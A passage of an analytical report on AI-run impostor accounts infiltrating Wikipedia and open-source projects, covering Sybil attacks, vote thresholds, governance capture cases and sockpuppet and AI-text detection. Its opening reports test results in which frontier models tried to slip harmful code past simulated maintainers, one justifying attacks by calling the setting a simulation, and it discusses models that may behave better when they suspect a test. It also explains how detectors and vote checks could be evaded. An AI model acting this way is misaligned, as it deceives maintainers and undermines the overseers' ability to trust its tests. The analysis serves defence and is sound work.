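| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code, mainly because it ran into difficulties or expected to. A more capable model with the same outlook might have gone further. Opus 5 held back mostly because it judged the attack to be wrong or outside its task.

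Anthropic's later models look much better than Mythos 5, but they may simply be better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). The newer models raised the possibility much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from that. Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful with real people. In 89% of runs, it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it sometimes used the idea of a simulation to justify an attack. However, some of the flaws it claimed to see in the simulation did not exist. For example, it rejected one 64-character code as fake because it miscounted the characters as 63.

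These percentages count attempts, not how often an AI account would fool a maintainer. The maintainers in the simulation were language models, and their willingness to accept a change is weak evidence of how a person would react. The simulation also couldn't reproduce the months of routine work, such as answering bug reports, that might separate a harmless change from a harmful one. A model can send both within the same 200 turns.

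The tests also differ from slow infiltration because AISI measured whether models would deceive people when nobody had told them to, whereas someone who wanted an AI-run impostor would give it a persona and instructions. A model that never deceives anyone on its own initiative might still agree to play a friendly volunteer for a year, especially since almost all of the volunteer's work would be honest.

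### Holding trust for months

None of these AI accounts gained a trusted role or held anyone's trust for months, whereas human impostors have kept going for years. Kai Gritun had been on GitHub for about two weeks when Socket drew attention to it. TomWikiAssist edited articles for a few days, and the myNetwork agent was active for 34 hours. The bots that Doshi and colleagues tested needed to last only 20 minutes.

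This gap exists partly because the agents in these cases appeared only in 2026, and a trusted role usually takes longer to earn than the time they have had. An account that started on the same day as Kai Gritun would have to wait until April 2027 to match the 14 months Jia Tan spent gaining direct control of the code, and until February 2028 to reach the two years that successful Wikipedia candidates usually need. The 2026 incidents therefore can't show that agents are incapable of earning a trusted role, because hardly any agent this capable has had time to try.

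They do suggest that an agent might go wrong through poor judgement and impatience. Kai Gritun had little trouble getting work accepted, and the pull request to myNetwork didn't fail simply because it came from an AI. But TomWikiAssist turned a polite question into a formal grievance, and the myNetwork agent kept arguing for code that someone had already exposed. Human colleagues remember behaviour like that. Better models may stop making such mistakes, and an operator could prevent many of them now by checking an agent's messages before they went out, though this would take some of the labour that AI was supposed to save.

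Keeping a persona consistent over a year also depends on the agent's notes, because it would have to summarise its own history many times. The agent would lose anything a summary left out, such as a promise to a colleague or a detail of an invented job, unless the operator had stored it elsewhere. Errors can also survive in these notes. In the myNetwork case, the agent held a mistaken belief about the maintainer through hours of work and kept finding new arguments for it.

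The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Kai Gritun told a maintainer who worked for a security company that it was an AI. TomWikiAssist put a notice on its user page, and AISI had complete records of what its agents did. An AI-run account that had quietly become a co-maintainer would have made no such disclosure and left no such public record. The first such account is most likely to appear in a small software project, where it can gain access soonest.

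## Does one captured role make the next easier to capture?

An operator who gets one AI-run account into a trusted role may be able to use that role to help other accounts get in. A rough measure of this help is the average number of further accounts that each captured role brings in before someone discovers it. If the average is one half, an account that got in without help leads to only one more in total (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth, and so on). If the average is above one, the group tends to grow until it runs out of roles or people act against it. Nobody has measured this number for any open project, but it depends on what the role allows its holder to do and how the project chooses its leaders.

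### What needs a role and what needs only numbers

| How influence spreads | What the operator needs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Voting for allies | Enough eligible accounts | Eligibility rules, checks for duplicates, honest turnout |
| Vouching for someone | A good reputation, with or without a role | Other members' own judgement |
| Granting rights | A trusted role | Which rights the role can grant |
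| Approving an ally's work | A trusted role in most software projects; ordinary accounts in a Wikipedia discussion | Independent reviewers |
| Blocking opponents | An administrator account | Other administrators, who can lift the block |
| Driving honest volunteers away | Persistence, though a role makes it easier | Colleagues who step in |

The shortest route is in software, where a maintainer can often appoint an ally directly, without the vote that Wikipedia requires.

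Accounts without a role can still help another account gain one. The users who pressed Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils were only names on a mailing list. But when the AI agent used a second account to post a favourable review of its own code, it persuaded nobody, because that account had no history. The same review from an established maintainer might have ended the argument.

Captured reviewers also weaken the checks on each other's work. If one of the three reviewers in the earlier example secretly works for the attacker, the share of harmful changes that get through rises from one in eight to one in four. If two do, it rises to one in two.

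### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, someone tries to gain influence over a system by creating many identities that are counted as separate people. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard this is to prevent in networks of computers that share storage or calculations and have no central owner. Such networks give the same job to several computers as a safeguard, but this is useless if the computers all secretly belong to one attacker.

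Douceur distinguished entities, which are real participants, from identities, which are the names they present to others. He assumed, in the defenders' favor, that every message arrives, nobody can flood the network, and nobody has enough computing power to break its encryption. But participants know each other only through messages, and no central authority confirms who is who. A participant can therefore either test each new identity itself or rely on identities it has already accepted.

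A test for false identities must be a task that one entity could not do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle that takes most of a weak computer's power. An attacker with 100 times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can still pass as 100 participants. If identities are tested at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each test, so there is no limit on the number of false identities.

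Vouching has a similar weakness. Suppose the system admits any newcomer that three accepted identities vouch for. The attacker needs resources to establish the first three false identities, but those three can then vouch for as many more as the attacker likes. Honest participants can also weaken the system by running their checks separately. If there are 100 of them and five vouchers are enough, even a weak attacker can get 20 identities accepted by showing a different one to each group of five.

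Douceur concluded that without a central authority, a system can prevent Sybil attacks only if participants have nearly equal resources, all test every identity at the same time, and require more vouchers for each identity than there are bad participants in the whole system. He considered these conditions unrealistic for large systems. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later sorted 90 papers and found that about half either recommended some form of trusted certification or described the problem without solving it.

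Wikipedia's threshold of 500 edits and 30 days works like one of Douceur's tests, with labour as the resource, and accounts can take it at any time. A patient person could always pass it repeatedly, but most people can do similar amounts of work, so few could keep many accounts active at once. An operator whose agents do the work of a hundred volunteers could keep many active at the same time.

Douceur's result only partly applies to open projects. The computers in his proof follow a fixed rule for accepting identities, whereas people can read what an account has written, ignore a recommendation they distrust and change their minds later. The proof is a good reason not to rely on edit counts or a fixed number of endorsements alone, but it can't be used to predict how often attentive members would fail to spot a false colleague.

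### Why links of trust help only up to a point

Some systems make vouching safer by limiting how much trust can pass through each recommendation. A few members known to be honest pass a fixed amount of trust to the people they vouch for, who pass some of it on. An operator can create 10,000 accounts that all vouch for one another, but trust can reach them only through recommendations from honest members. If there are three such recommendations and each carries enough trust to admit ten accounts, at most 30 of the 10,000 will get in. *SybilGuard* (2006), by Haifeng Yu and colleagues, relies on links between honest and false accounts being scarce.

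This works as long as honest members seldom vouch for false accounts. With 300 recommendations instead of three, the limit in the example rises to 3,000. Slow infiltration earns these recommendations, because honest members will sincerely vouch for an impostor who has done two years of good work. Two respected administrators nominated Eostrix, for example. An impostor who reaches a role so senior that the system treats it as a starting point for trust can pass trust to allies without anyone's recommendation.

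### How many votes it takes

The arithmetic of an election shows what numbers alone can do. Suppose that 200 honest people vote, that 60% of them support a candidate, and that the candidate needs 70%. The operator's accounts all vote in favour. Let *H* be the number of honest voters, *p* the share of them in favour, *t* the threshold and *s* the number of controlled votes. The candidate passes if

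(*pH* + *s*) / (*H* + *s*) ≥ *t*,

which rearranges to

*s* ≥ *H*(*t* − *p*) / (1 − *t*).

With these figures, *s* must be at least 200 × 0.1 / 0.3, or 66.7, so the operator needs 67 accounts. The candidate then has 187 votes out of 267, just over 70%.

Blocking a candidate is easier. If 80% of the honest voters support someone and the controlled accounts all vote against, the candidate fails when

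*pH* / (*H* + *s*) < *t*, or *s* > *H*(*p* − *t*) / *t*.

If a candidate has 160 of 200 votes and needs 70% to pass, it takes 29 more opposing accounts to block them, because 160 out of 229 is just under 70%. A threshold this high keeps out weak candidates, but it also lets each opposing vote offset more than two supporting ones. A group that already holds a few roles could use this to keep out honest newcomers who might challenge it.

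Keeping a role can also take fewer votes than winning one, because the election threshold falls to 55% after a recall petition. If half of 200 honest voters support the administrator, 23 controlled votes are enough to keep the role, while a new candidate with the same honest support would need 134.

Turnout and the candidate's popularity greatly affect these figures. With only 50 honest voters, 17 accounts would be enough for the candidate with 60% support to pass, and eight would block the one with 80%. With 200 honest voters, a candidate with 68% support would need 14 accounts to pass, and an impostor as popular as Eostrix would need none.

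Real elections add obstacles. To become eligible to vote on English Wikipedia, 67 accounts would have to make at least 33,500 edits between them. CheckUsers might then strike some of their votes from a secret ballot as duplicates. In a public request for adminship, other editors can see who is voting and ask why, and the officials who decide close results can use their judgement. If someone notices a controlled vote, it can also hurt the operator by giving investigators a link between the candidate and the operator's other accounts.

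### Chinese Wikipedia

Checks for duplicate accounts don't help when the allied voters are all real people. In September 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users and removed administrator rights from 12 after investigating members of a group called Wikimedians of Mainland China. The group dated from 2017 and claimed more than 280 members, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans seven Chinese users citing "security risk"*. Its stated purpose was to teach newcomers to edit Wikipedia and to promote the site in China.

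Hong Kong Free Press reported that users from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan were competing for administrator roles. Some users also reportedly canvassed outside Wikipedia to get mainland administrators elected. Global Voices' *Behind Chinese Wikipedia user ban* (2021) recounts that the contest affected articles, since mainland and Hong Kong editors were fighting over how to describe the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

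Other editors had tried to hold the administrators to account. A Hong Kong user called 1233 wrote in The Signpost that two attempts to remove an administrator called Techyan had failed to get proper answers from him over more than 180 days. According to 1233, members of the mainland group responded by calling 1233 a supporter of Hong Kong independence, which made him a target for mainland editors. This is one side's account, but the tactic he describes can discourage opponents without any special powers.

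The foundation was worried about roles as well as articles. Maggie Dennis, one of its vice presidents, described infiltration of elected bodies and of positions with access to personal information. The investigation took nearly a year, according to Wikipedia's article on the affair, and four of the ten most active administrators lost their powers. Unlike the people who complained locally, the foundation could act without winning a local vote.

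### Croatian Wikipedia

Croatian Wikipedia is the most complete example of one role leading to others. A small group of administrators controlled it from at least 2011 to 2020 and used it to spread far-right versions of history. From 2017 to 2020, for example, its article on Jasenovac called the site a "collection and labor camp", although it was a concentration camp where the Croatian fascist regime murdered prisoners during the Second World War.

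*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) draws on interviews with 15 people about how Croatian Wikipedia was captured and why the Serbian edition, which faced similar pressures, seemed to avoid it. Croatian Wikipedia's founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time, one of them was practically the only active bureaucrat, so hardly anyone else could appoint administrators. Another built a loyal following and, according to an experienced volunteer who handles cases across Wikipedia's editions, installed friendly administrators and two CheckUsers. One of those CheckUsers later fabricated data to try to clear himself.

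This disabled several safeguards at once. A CheckUser is supposed to find sockpuppets, and the group used sockpuppets to win administrator elections. Serbian Wikipedia made that harder by requiring voters to have some recent edits and an account at least three months old. Croatian Wikipedia had no documented blocking policy, so administrators could find a pretext for blocking almost anyone. They blocked one editor for hate speech after the editor complained of far-right bias. Administrators also kept deleting another editor's work on gay and transgender subjects over details of language and style.

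Many volunteers left. Each departure left fewer honest voters and fewer people to check articles, so the group could gain power without growing. The leading administrator, Kubura, ran about 80 sockpuppets, while the whole edition averaged 181 active editors a month from 2016. The sockpuppets outnumbered the 67 accounts in the worked example, though they may not all have been active or eligible to vote at the same time.

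Opponents inside the project repeatedly tried and failed to regain control. Editors had complained since about 2007, and in 2013 a Facebook page began to publicise the worst articles. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* reports that the foundation got involved in 2020, after the discovery that Kubura had used sockpuppets to manipulate discussions and elections. That November, editors from across Wikimedia's projects discussed the case and banned Kubura from all of them. Other administrators lost their roles, and new ones took over.

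Kharazian and colleagues give volunteers most of the credit for this. The foundation's report came in June 2021, after the ban. Smallbones (2021) writes in *Croatian Wikipedia* that the report's anonymous author called the earlier failure to solve the problem a "significant weakness" in how the whole movement governs itself, and warned that the banned administrators might come back under new names and try again.

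Some Wikipedia editions have rules that make capture almost impossible to undo locally. On Azerbaijani Wikipedia, removing an administrator required a majority vote of the administrators, so a group that controlled half of them could protect all its members. *Admin abuse leads to mass-desysop proposal on Azerbaijani Wikipedia* (Pythoncoder, 2019) reports that this rule led an outsider to propose removing all the administrators at once.

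### What made the difference, and how sure anyone can be

Kharazian and colleagues think three things made Croatian Wikipedia vulnerable. It had an audience worth capturing, a closed circle chose its leaders, and personal relationships counted for more than written rules. By contrast, the early Serbian edition opened its leadership to newcomers. One of its founders said that anyone who edited for a month became an administrator, and anyone who edited for two became a bureaucrat. This produced a large group of leaders with very different politics, and no faction could easily get rid of the others.

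That remedy would be dangerous against AI-run accounts. Giving newcomers power after a month protected Serbian Wikipedia because each newcomer was likely to be a different person with their own opinions. If one operator ran half of the newcomers, the same policy would let that operator take over the project within weeks. The safer lessons are to set written limits on what administrators can do and to have a way to remove them that doesn't depend on their friends.

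The comparison also looks less clear than it did in 2023. On 30 March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six Serbian Wikipedia editors, including administrators, from all its projects (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026, *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*). Three more administrators then gave up their rights. News reports mostly described the six as an ultranationalist group, but an experienced Serbian editor told The Signpost that they did not seem connected and included both supporters and opponents of the government. The foundation gave no public reasons. The bans might mean that Serbian Wikipedia's safeguards eventually failed too, or might have nothing to do with capture.

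The first captured role is also worth much more in small Wikipedia editions and small software projects than in large ones. Serbian Wikipedia had only ten active administrators after the bans, so three allies would be almost a third of them. English Wikipedia had 411 in April 2026, a record low, but three allies would still be less than 1%. One person Kharazian and colleagues interviewed thought that cliques pose little risk to English Wikipedia because its power structures are already well established.

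All these groups consisted of people. The foundation thought the Croatian group included real-life friends and political allies. Those ties would have made it easier to cooperate but limited how many people the group could recruit. AI agents would remove that limit, but unlike a group of friends, they would share an operator, and evidence about that operator could expose all of them.

### How large a determined minority has to be

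A group can change a project's customs without winning a vote if other members go along with it. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with small online groups. Members worked in pairs to choose a name for a person in a photograph and earned money when they chose the same one. After a group had settled on a name, people working for the researchers began to insist on a different one. When these people made up about a quarter of the group, most of the others switched, while smaller minorities generally failed.

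Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar naming game among language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. A committed minority could overturn a convention there too, but the size of the minority needed varied widely with the model and the convention being replaced. A project whose honest members let their agents take part in discussions might therefore be easier or harder to sway than one where only people take part.

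A quarter should not be taken as the danger level for Wikipedia. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to prefer one name over another, except that matching paid. Wikipedia's editors care about their rules and have years of recorded arguments behind them. Still, the relevant number is the share of people who take part. A quarter of a 12-person discussion about whether a source is reliable is only three accounts. (In the voting example, 67 of 267 voters is also about a quarter, but that is a coincidence.)

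### Code that copies itself through trusted accounts

Malicious code can spread from one trusted account to another much faster than a person can build alliances. In September 2025, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It stole publishing credentials from developers' machines and used them to release infected versions of other packages they maintained. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the program had compromised more than 500 packages. In March 2026, a self-copying script spread on Wikimedia's sites through the accounts of people whose browsers ran it.

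In both cases, one compromised account led to others without anyone persuading a voter or a maintainer. The damage depends on whose account the code reaches. On Wikipedia, an interface administrator's account would be among the worst to have compromised. An impostor who had earned that role could release such code deliberately.

This kind of spread gives an attacker access without earning the attacker's accounts a good reputation. Code that alters hundreds of packages or pages attracts attention quickly, and administrators can then revoke the stolen credentials and restore the earlier versions. The group on Croatian Wikipedia spread far more slowly and kept its roles for most of a decade.

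## Can moderators detect automated accounts in time?

Moderators need to find an AI-run impostor before it gains a trusted role, because afterwards it can protect itself and help its allies. Most moderation tools are designed to detect harm in a single edit or code change. An impostor that is still earning trust does no harm, so moderators would have to find it through its links to other accounts or signs that its writing is AI-generated.

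### What each layer sees

Wikipedia's fastest defence is software that scores new edits and reverts the ones most likely to be vandalism. In a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, engineers estimated that one such program, Automoderator, would have a false positive rate of about 1% at the setting they planned to test. (A false positive is a harmless edit that the program flags.) These programs judge edits one at a time, so they won't detect an automated account that repairs citations correctly.

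Volunteers who watch the list of recent changes notice subtler problems, but they watch some articles much more closely than others. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) describes the experiences of editors who maintain the articles on the Russo-Ukrainian war. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, biased or false information often lasted longer in articles less central to the war. The editors saw no conclusive evidence of a state-backed operation and no obvious signs of coordination. There may have been no such operation, or the editors may have missed a well-run one because they saw its edits one article at a time.

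Anyone who suspects that two accounts share an operator can ask for a sockpuppet investigation. In the procedure Miller and colleagues describe, the accuser presents evidence, and an administrator or a specialist clerk compares how the accounts behave. If the resemblance is convincing, a CheckUser looks at their IP addresses and other technical details. This order protects people's privacy, but somebody has to become suspicious before anyone looks at these details.

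Wikimedia Phabricator's *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers* (2025) documents work on a tool that uses platform signals to show CheckUsers suspicious accounts, whether or not anyone has complained. The ticket does not report the tool's accuracy. The team responsible for safety tools was also working on a new captcha, a test meant to keep out programs, according to Wikimania's *Updates from the Product Safety and Integrity team* (2025).

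In software, the main layer is code review, which examines what a change would do. It worked against the AI agent that targeted myNetwork. But an impostor's first hundred patches may contain no harmful code for a reviewer to find. Review may stop the eventual attack if someone still checks the impostor's code after they become a maintainer.

| Layer | What it examines | What it would see of an AI-run account that does good work |
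|---|---|---|
| Automatic filters | One edit | Nothing wrong |
| Volunteers watching recent changes | One edit, sometimes an account's recent history | Useful edits, perhaps in a recognisable AI style |
| Comparison of style and timing | Text and activity from several accounts | Little, if each account writes and behaves differently |
| Comparison of aims and votes | What several accounts argue for and support | A pattern, once they start to act together |
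| CheckUser | IP addresses and browser details | A link, if the accounts share equipment or connections |
| Code review | What a change does | Nothing wrong until the harmful change arrives |

### Which clues would survive

Human operators often reveal themselves through their habits, as Icewhiz and Jia Tan may have done with their spelling mistakes. People also sleep, so two accounts run by one person tend to be active at related times. If a language model writes differently for each account and works at any hour, these clues become much weaker.

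Clues that come from the operator's goal are harder to remove. If the operator wants a source accepted as reliable, several of the accounts will eventually have to argue for it, even if they word their arguments differently. Accounts that get one another elected to trusted roles have to vote for the same candidates. Honest users who are friends also vote for the same candidates, but few of them will agree on twenty obscure votes in a row.

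Shared infrastructure is also hard to hide completely. An operator can give each account its own connection, but this costs more with every account, and one mistake could link several of them. The company whose model runs the accounts may have better evidence than the project, because its logs could link them all to one customer. Moderators can't see those logs, and Wikimedia's investigation of the agents on its sites took a lot of effort partly because investigators had to work out who was responsible.

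All these clues appear only when at least two accounts act together, so an account that works alone towards a trusted role shows none of them. An operator with many accounts could also keep them from acting together until one has the role, and the pattern would then appear too late.

### Matching accounts by their writing

Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, tested how well a program can recognise an operator's other accounts. They collected 23,610 investigations in which Wikipedia had confirmed sockpuppets and used the 13,549 with enough edits. For comparison, they added edits that other people made to the same articles in the same period.

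The program used only the article's title and the message editors can attach to explain an edit. It learned from the edits of the operator's most active account, then had to pick out edits by the operator's other accounts. This is closer to a real investigation than earlier tests, which let a program learn from a mixture of the operator's accounts and so revealed to it any attempt to write differently on some of them.

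Most earlier methods pooled old cases to learn how sockpuppets generally write. Meta-learning instead looks for a good starting point for learning one operator's habits. The researchers copied a general model, trained the copy briefly on one old case, and moved the general model a fifth of the way towards the trained copy. They repeated this over 12,194 cases and tested the model on the remaining 1,355.

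| Method | Chance of ranking a sockpuppet's edit above an honest one | Share of flagged edits that were sockpuppets' | Share of sockpuppets' edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 34% | 50% |
| Simple classifier | 66% | 60% | 68% |
| Main model, without old cases | 68% | 60% | 70% |
| Main model, old cases pooled | 63% | 51% | 75% |
| Main model, meta-learning | 79% | 69% | 71% |

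The model with meta-learning caught about as many sockpuppet edits as the same model without it, but wrongly flagged fewer innocent people. Two earlier studies reported higher scores on a measure that combines the last two columns (73 and 82, against 67 here), but they trained on a mixture of accounts, which is an easier task.

Even the best result is too weak to justify blocking an account. About three in ten flagged edits came from innocent editors, and that share would probably be higher on Wikipedia as a whole, where sockpuppets make far fewer than the third of edits they made in the test. The method also did badly when messages were blank, as almost a quarter were, or conventional, such as just the section name.

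Raszewski and De Kock did not test accounts run by AI. They expect operators to use language models to disguise their style or fully automate contributions, and call for tests against both. Their method relies on habits that carry over from one account to another, so it would probably work less well if a model gave each account different habits. They suggest adding the text of the edits, which might help more because it would show what an account was trying to achieve.

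### The banned editors of the war article

Miller and colleagues looked for links between accounts in what they edited rather than how they wrote. By March 2022, 1,766 users had edited the English article on the Russo-Ukrainian war. Wikipedia had blocked 89 of them, including three malfunctioning bots that the researchers left out. Of the remaining 86, it had blocked 41 for suspected sockpuppetry or after a CheckUser investigation.

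Across Wikipedia, those 86 accounts had made 794,771 edits to 332,990 pages. The researchers drew a network map linking each account to the pages it had edited, keeping only the 22,335 pages that at least two of the accounts had edited. Some accounts formed tight clusters, including one on Iraq, Libya and the Islamic State group that contained known sockpuppets. Three other accounts overlapped heavily on airports and commercial aviation.

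The researchers thought such a map of shared pages might reveal operators who split their work among several accounts. They quoted an administrator on two accounts that both wrote about airports, air crashes and politics but hardly ever edited the same articles. One had recently worked on the iPhone 12 article and the other on the iPhone 13 article. But a map of shared pages is poorly suited to finding accounts that avoid each other's pages, as a careful operator's accounts consistently would.

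A second map connected editors to the state-affiliated websites they had cited in the war article. Analysts found links to these sites in 22 of the 681 edits the blocked accounts had made to the article, and judged that 16 of the 22 promoted narratives consistent with Russian information warfare. The map also produced a new lead, an unregistered and unblocked editor who had added the same link as two known sockpuppets, in an edit that matched one of theirs almost word for word.

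None of this proved coordination, since people who care about aviation will edit the same articles. The researchers also studied only blocked accounts, so they couldn't tell whether honest editors would have produced similar clusters. When they looked for other pages where the blocked accounts often cited state-affiliated sites, the results included the page on the 2021 Formula One season. Miller told The Record that the aim was to describe known suspicious behaviour so that the description might one day help to find more.

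Prieto Chavana, Inskip and colleagues (2024) added the missing comparison in a follow-up, *Identifying Sock-Puppets on Wikipedia*, which covered 855 blocked and 1,133 unblocked editors of 48 pages about Ukraine or the war. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each edit as a set of numbers, averaged these for each editor, and grouped editors with similar averages.

The 176 resulting groups mostly reflected the subjects people wrote about and did not separate blocked editors from honest ones. But a few contained sockpuppets with a common aim. In one group of eight accounts, all working on the article about the war's casualties, one person ran the four that Wikipedia had banned for sockpuppetry. Another group of ten was fighting over whether Ukraine is in Central or Eastern Europe. Five of them were sockpuppets, and three of those were known to be run by the same person.

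This is modest evidence that shared aims can link accounts whose wording differs. A human investigator would still need to check the groups, because the method could put honest editors in the same group as sockpuppets they agreed with. The method would also be less useful against accounts that spend nearly all their time on unrelated routine work, since averaging would obscure the few edits that mattered to their operator.

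### Detecting AI-written text

Moderators can also check whether a language model wrote an account's text. The best commercial detectors are now good at recognising prose that a model wrote from scratch. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 200 texts by people and a set of texts from recent models, and neither made a mistake. But the human sample was small. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still have about a 13% chance of flagging none of the 200.

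Detection is less reliable when a person and a model both wrote the text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both detectors rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". But also counting GPTZero's "mixed" and less confident verdicts raised its false positive rate about tenfold. A moderator who wants to catch partly AI-written text therefore has to accept many more false accusations.

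*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. The researchers then had a language model polish some abstracts and write others afresh from the papers. Pangram flagged about 97% of the fresh abstracts and GPTZero about 85%. For the polished abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% and GPTZero 38% to 49%, depending on the period.

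Finally, the researchers put all the AI versions through a commercial tool that rewrites text to avoid detection, and both detectors missed at least 96% of them. Yet the same detectors had flagged many authors who had only had their own abstract polished. The researchers did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made sense, which would matter on Wikipedia, where other editors read the result.

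Many detectors are even less accurate on the kinds of text that Wikipedia editors use models to write. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on whole articles that models wrote from a title, and on tasks editors use models for, such as continuing a paragraph, summarising an article or making a biased sentence neutral. Four ready-made detectors were right more than 93% of the time on the whole articles, but only 47% to 73% of the time on the editors' tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

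Detectors that the researchers trained on the same task did much better, scoring about 80% to 92% on passages of a paragraph or more, but only about 65% on single sentences. They usually did poorly on tasks they had not been trained on. The study used older models such as GPT-4o and did not test Pangram or GPTZero, so its figures may not apply to the newest models or the best detectors. Short edits will likely remain hard to classify, because a single corrected sentence contains very little text to judge.

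Even correctly detecting AI-written text would not identify an impostor, because many honest editors use AI, and Wikipedia permits some uses, including translation and minor copyediting. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a more useful role for a detector, which is to find text that needs checking against its sources. The organisation, which brings students and other newcomers to Wikipedia, runs their contributions through Pangram. If Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the author to show that each claim appears in its source, while text that passes can stay.

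Checking whether cited sources support the text is useful because AI-written text often fails this check. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the AI detector Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 articles, and that more than two-thirds of those contained claims their cited sources didn't support. However, an AI-run account whose citations were all accurate would still pass this check. Wiki Education also says it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

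### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose 100 of a project's 100,000 accounts are impostors, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 impostors and 999 honest accounts, so only about 8% of its flags will be right, and it will miss ten impostors.

In general, if a share *s* of accounts are impostors, and the detector flags a share *d* of them and a share *f* of honest accounts, the share of flags that are right is

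*sd* / (*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

The false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half the flags in the example to be right. None of the tests above was large enough, or close enough to real moderation, to establish a rate that low.

The same 1% false-positive rate is much less of a problem when the detector looks for something common. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, which The Signpost covered in 2024, used detectors set to flag no more than 1% of older articles. They flagged as many as 5% of new ones, so at least four-fifths of those flags were probably right. A detector can therefore give a good estimate of how much AI text Wikipedia contains even if it is unreliable for identifying which editors are impostors.

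If the project blocked every account the detector flagged, it would lose 11 honest contributors for each impostor it removed. If volunteers instead spent an hour on each case, they would need 1,089 hours, or about 12 for each impostor they found. Meanwhile, 999 honest contributors would be under suspicion for something they could hardly disprove. Someone who has made thirty edits has little reason to stay and argue, whereas an AI-run account could keep answering every question.

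False alarms would also affect some groups more than others. Karr and colleagues warn that people who write in a second language may trigger detectors when they use AI to translate or polish their own work. In their sample, Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but 2% of chemistry abstracts. Theologians may have used AI more, but the detectors also gave higher scores to text with long and academic words, which are common in encyclopedias.

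Checking people repeatedly produces more false accusations. If a project ran the detector every month and its errors were independent, an honest editor would have about a 21% chance of being falsely accused at least once within two years. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so that most honest editors would never be accused, but a few whose natural style resembles a model's would be accused every month.

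A second kind of evidence helps a great deal. If investigators apply another test, equally accurate but independent of the first, to the 1,089 flagged accounts, it will flag 81 impostors and about ten honest people, so 89% of the accounts still under suspicion will be impostors. Combining a test of writing style with a test of voting patterns might achieve this, but two tests of writing style wouldn't, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

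Moderators can also get more reliable flags by screening groups where impostors are more common. If one in 20 candidates for a trusted role were an impostor, 83% of the original detector's flags would be right. Nobody knows the true share, but candidates are few enough for people to examine each one closely. Reviewing them is also the last chance to find an impostor before it has any power.

### How each side adapts

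An operator can study any test that is open to the public. If a detector is on sale, the operator can run an account's text through it before posting, and if a project announces that it looks for accounts active at the same hours, the operator can change the hours. Keeping the tests secret slows this down. Wikimedia Phabricator shows that Wikimedia restricted access to parts of its work on the suggested investigations tool, and that one developer declined to discuss some of the tool's limitations in public. But secrecy makes it harder for people to defend themselves against an accusation, and for anyone else to judge whether the tool works.

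AI helps attackers most when moderators judge text by its surface features and a person has to investigate every alert. A model can change an account's writing style in seconds, while each false alarm takes up a volunteer's time. Attackers also benefit when they lose little from having an account blocked, because they can then use each failure to learn about the detection method.

Defenders gain more from evidence that attackers can't see or change. Only CheckUsers and Wikimedia's staff can compare connection data across accounts. Edit histories are public, and Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* explains how outsiders can search them for inauthentic editing, by hand or with automated tools. A language model could read ten years of an editor's work in an afternoon, which would make gradual bias like Wifione's easier to see.

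AI could also check whether a claim appears in its source or what a piece of code does. Wiki Education is looking for a way to automate source checks. These checks are harder to evade than checks of style, because the easiest way to pass is to do honest work. They would still miss accurate but one-sided edits, even if these continued for years. An attacker could also test harmful code on the same kind of AI reviewer before submitting it.

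Wikipedia's moderators may gain an advantage over time, because an account can't rewrite its past edits. If a better detector appears in 2028, moderators can run it on everything an account has done since 2026, so an impostor has to get past future tools as well as today's. In a software project, however, a maintainer who hides a backdoor needs to stay undetected only until enough people have installed the release.

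## Why persistent attackers are hard to deter

Moderators usually ban a bad account when they catch it, but the person behind it can register another within a minute. Whether that person returns depends on what they wanted and how much work they lost with the old account. Open projects have faced this problem for decades with trolls, people who disrupt a community to get a reaction.

### Attention as a reward

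For *Beyond Vandalism* (2010), Pnina Shachaf and Noriko Hara interviewed Hebrew Wikipedia administrators about trolls they had dealt with. The interviews suggested that the trolls' main motives were boredom, attention-seeking and revenge. The trolls treated Wikipedia as entertainment and enjoyed harming it. They acted alone, hid their identities and repeatedly did the same things. The motives are partly guesswork, because they were described by the administrators who banned the trolls. The repetition is better established, since the administrators saw it themselves.

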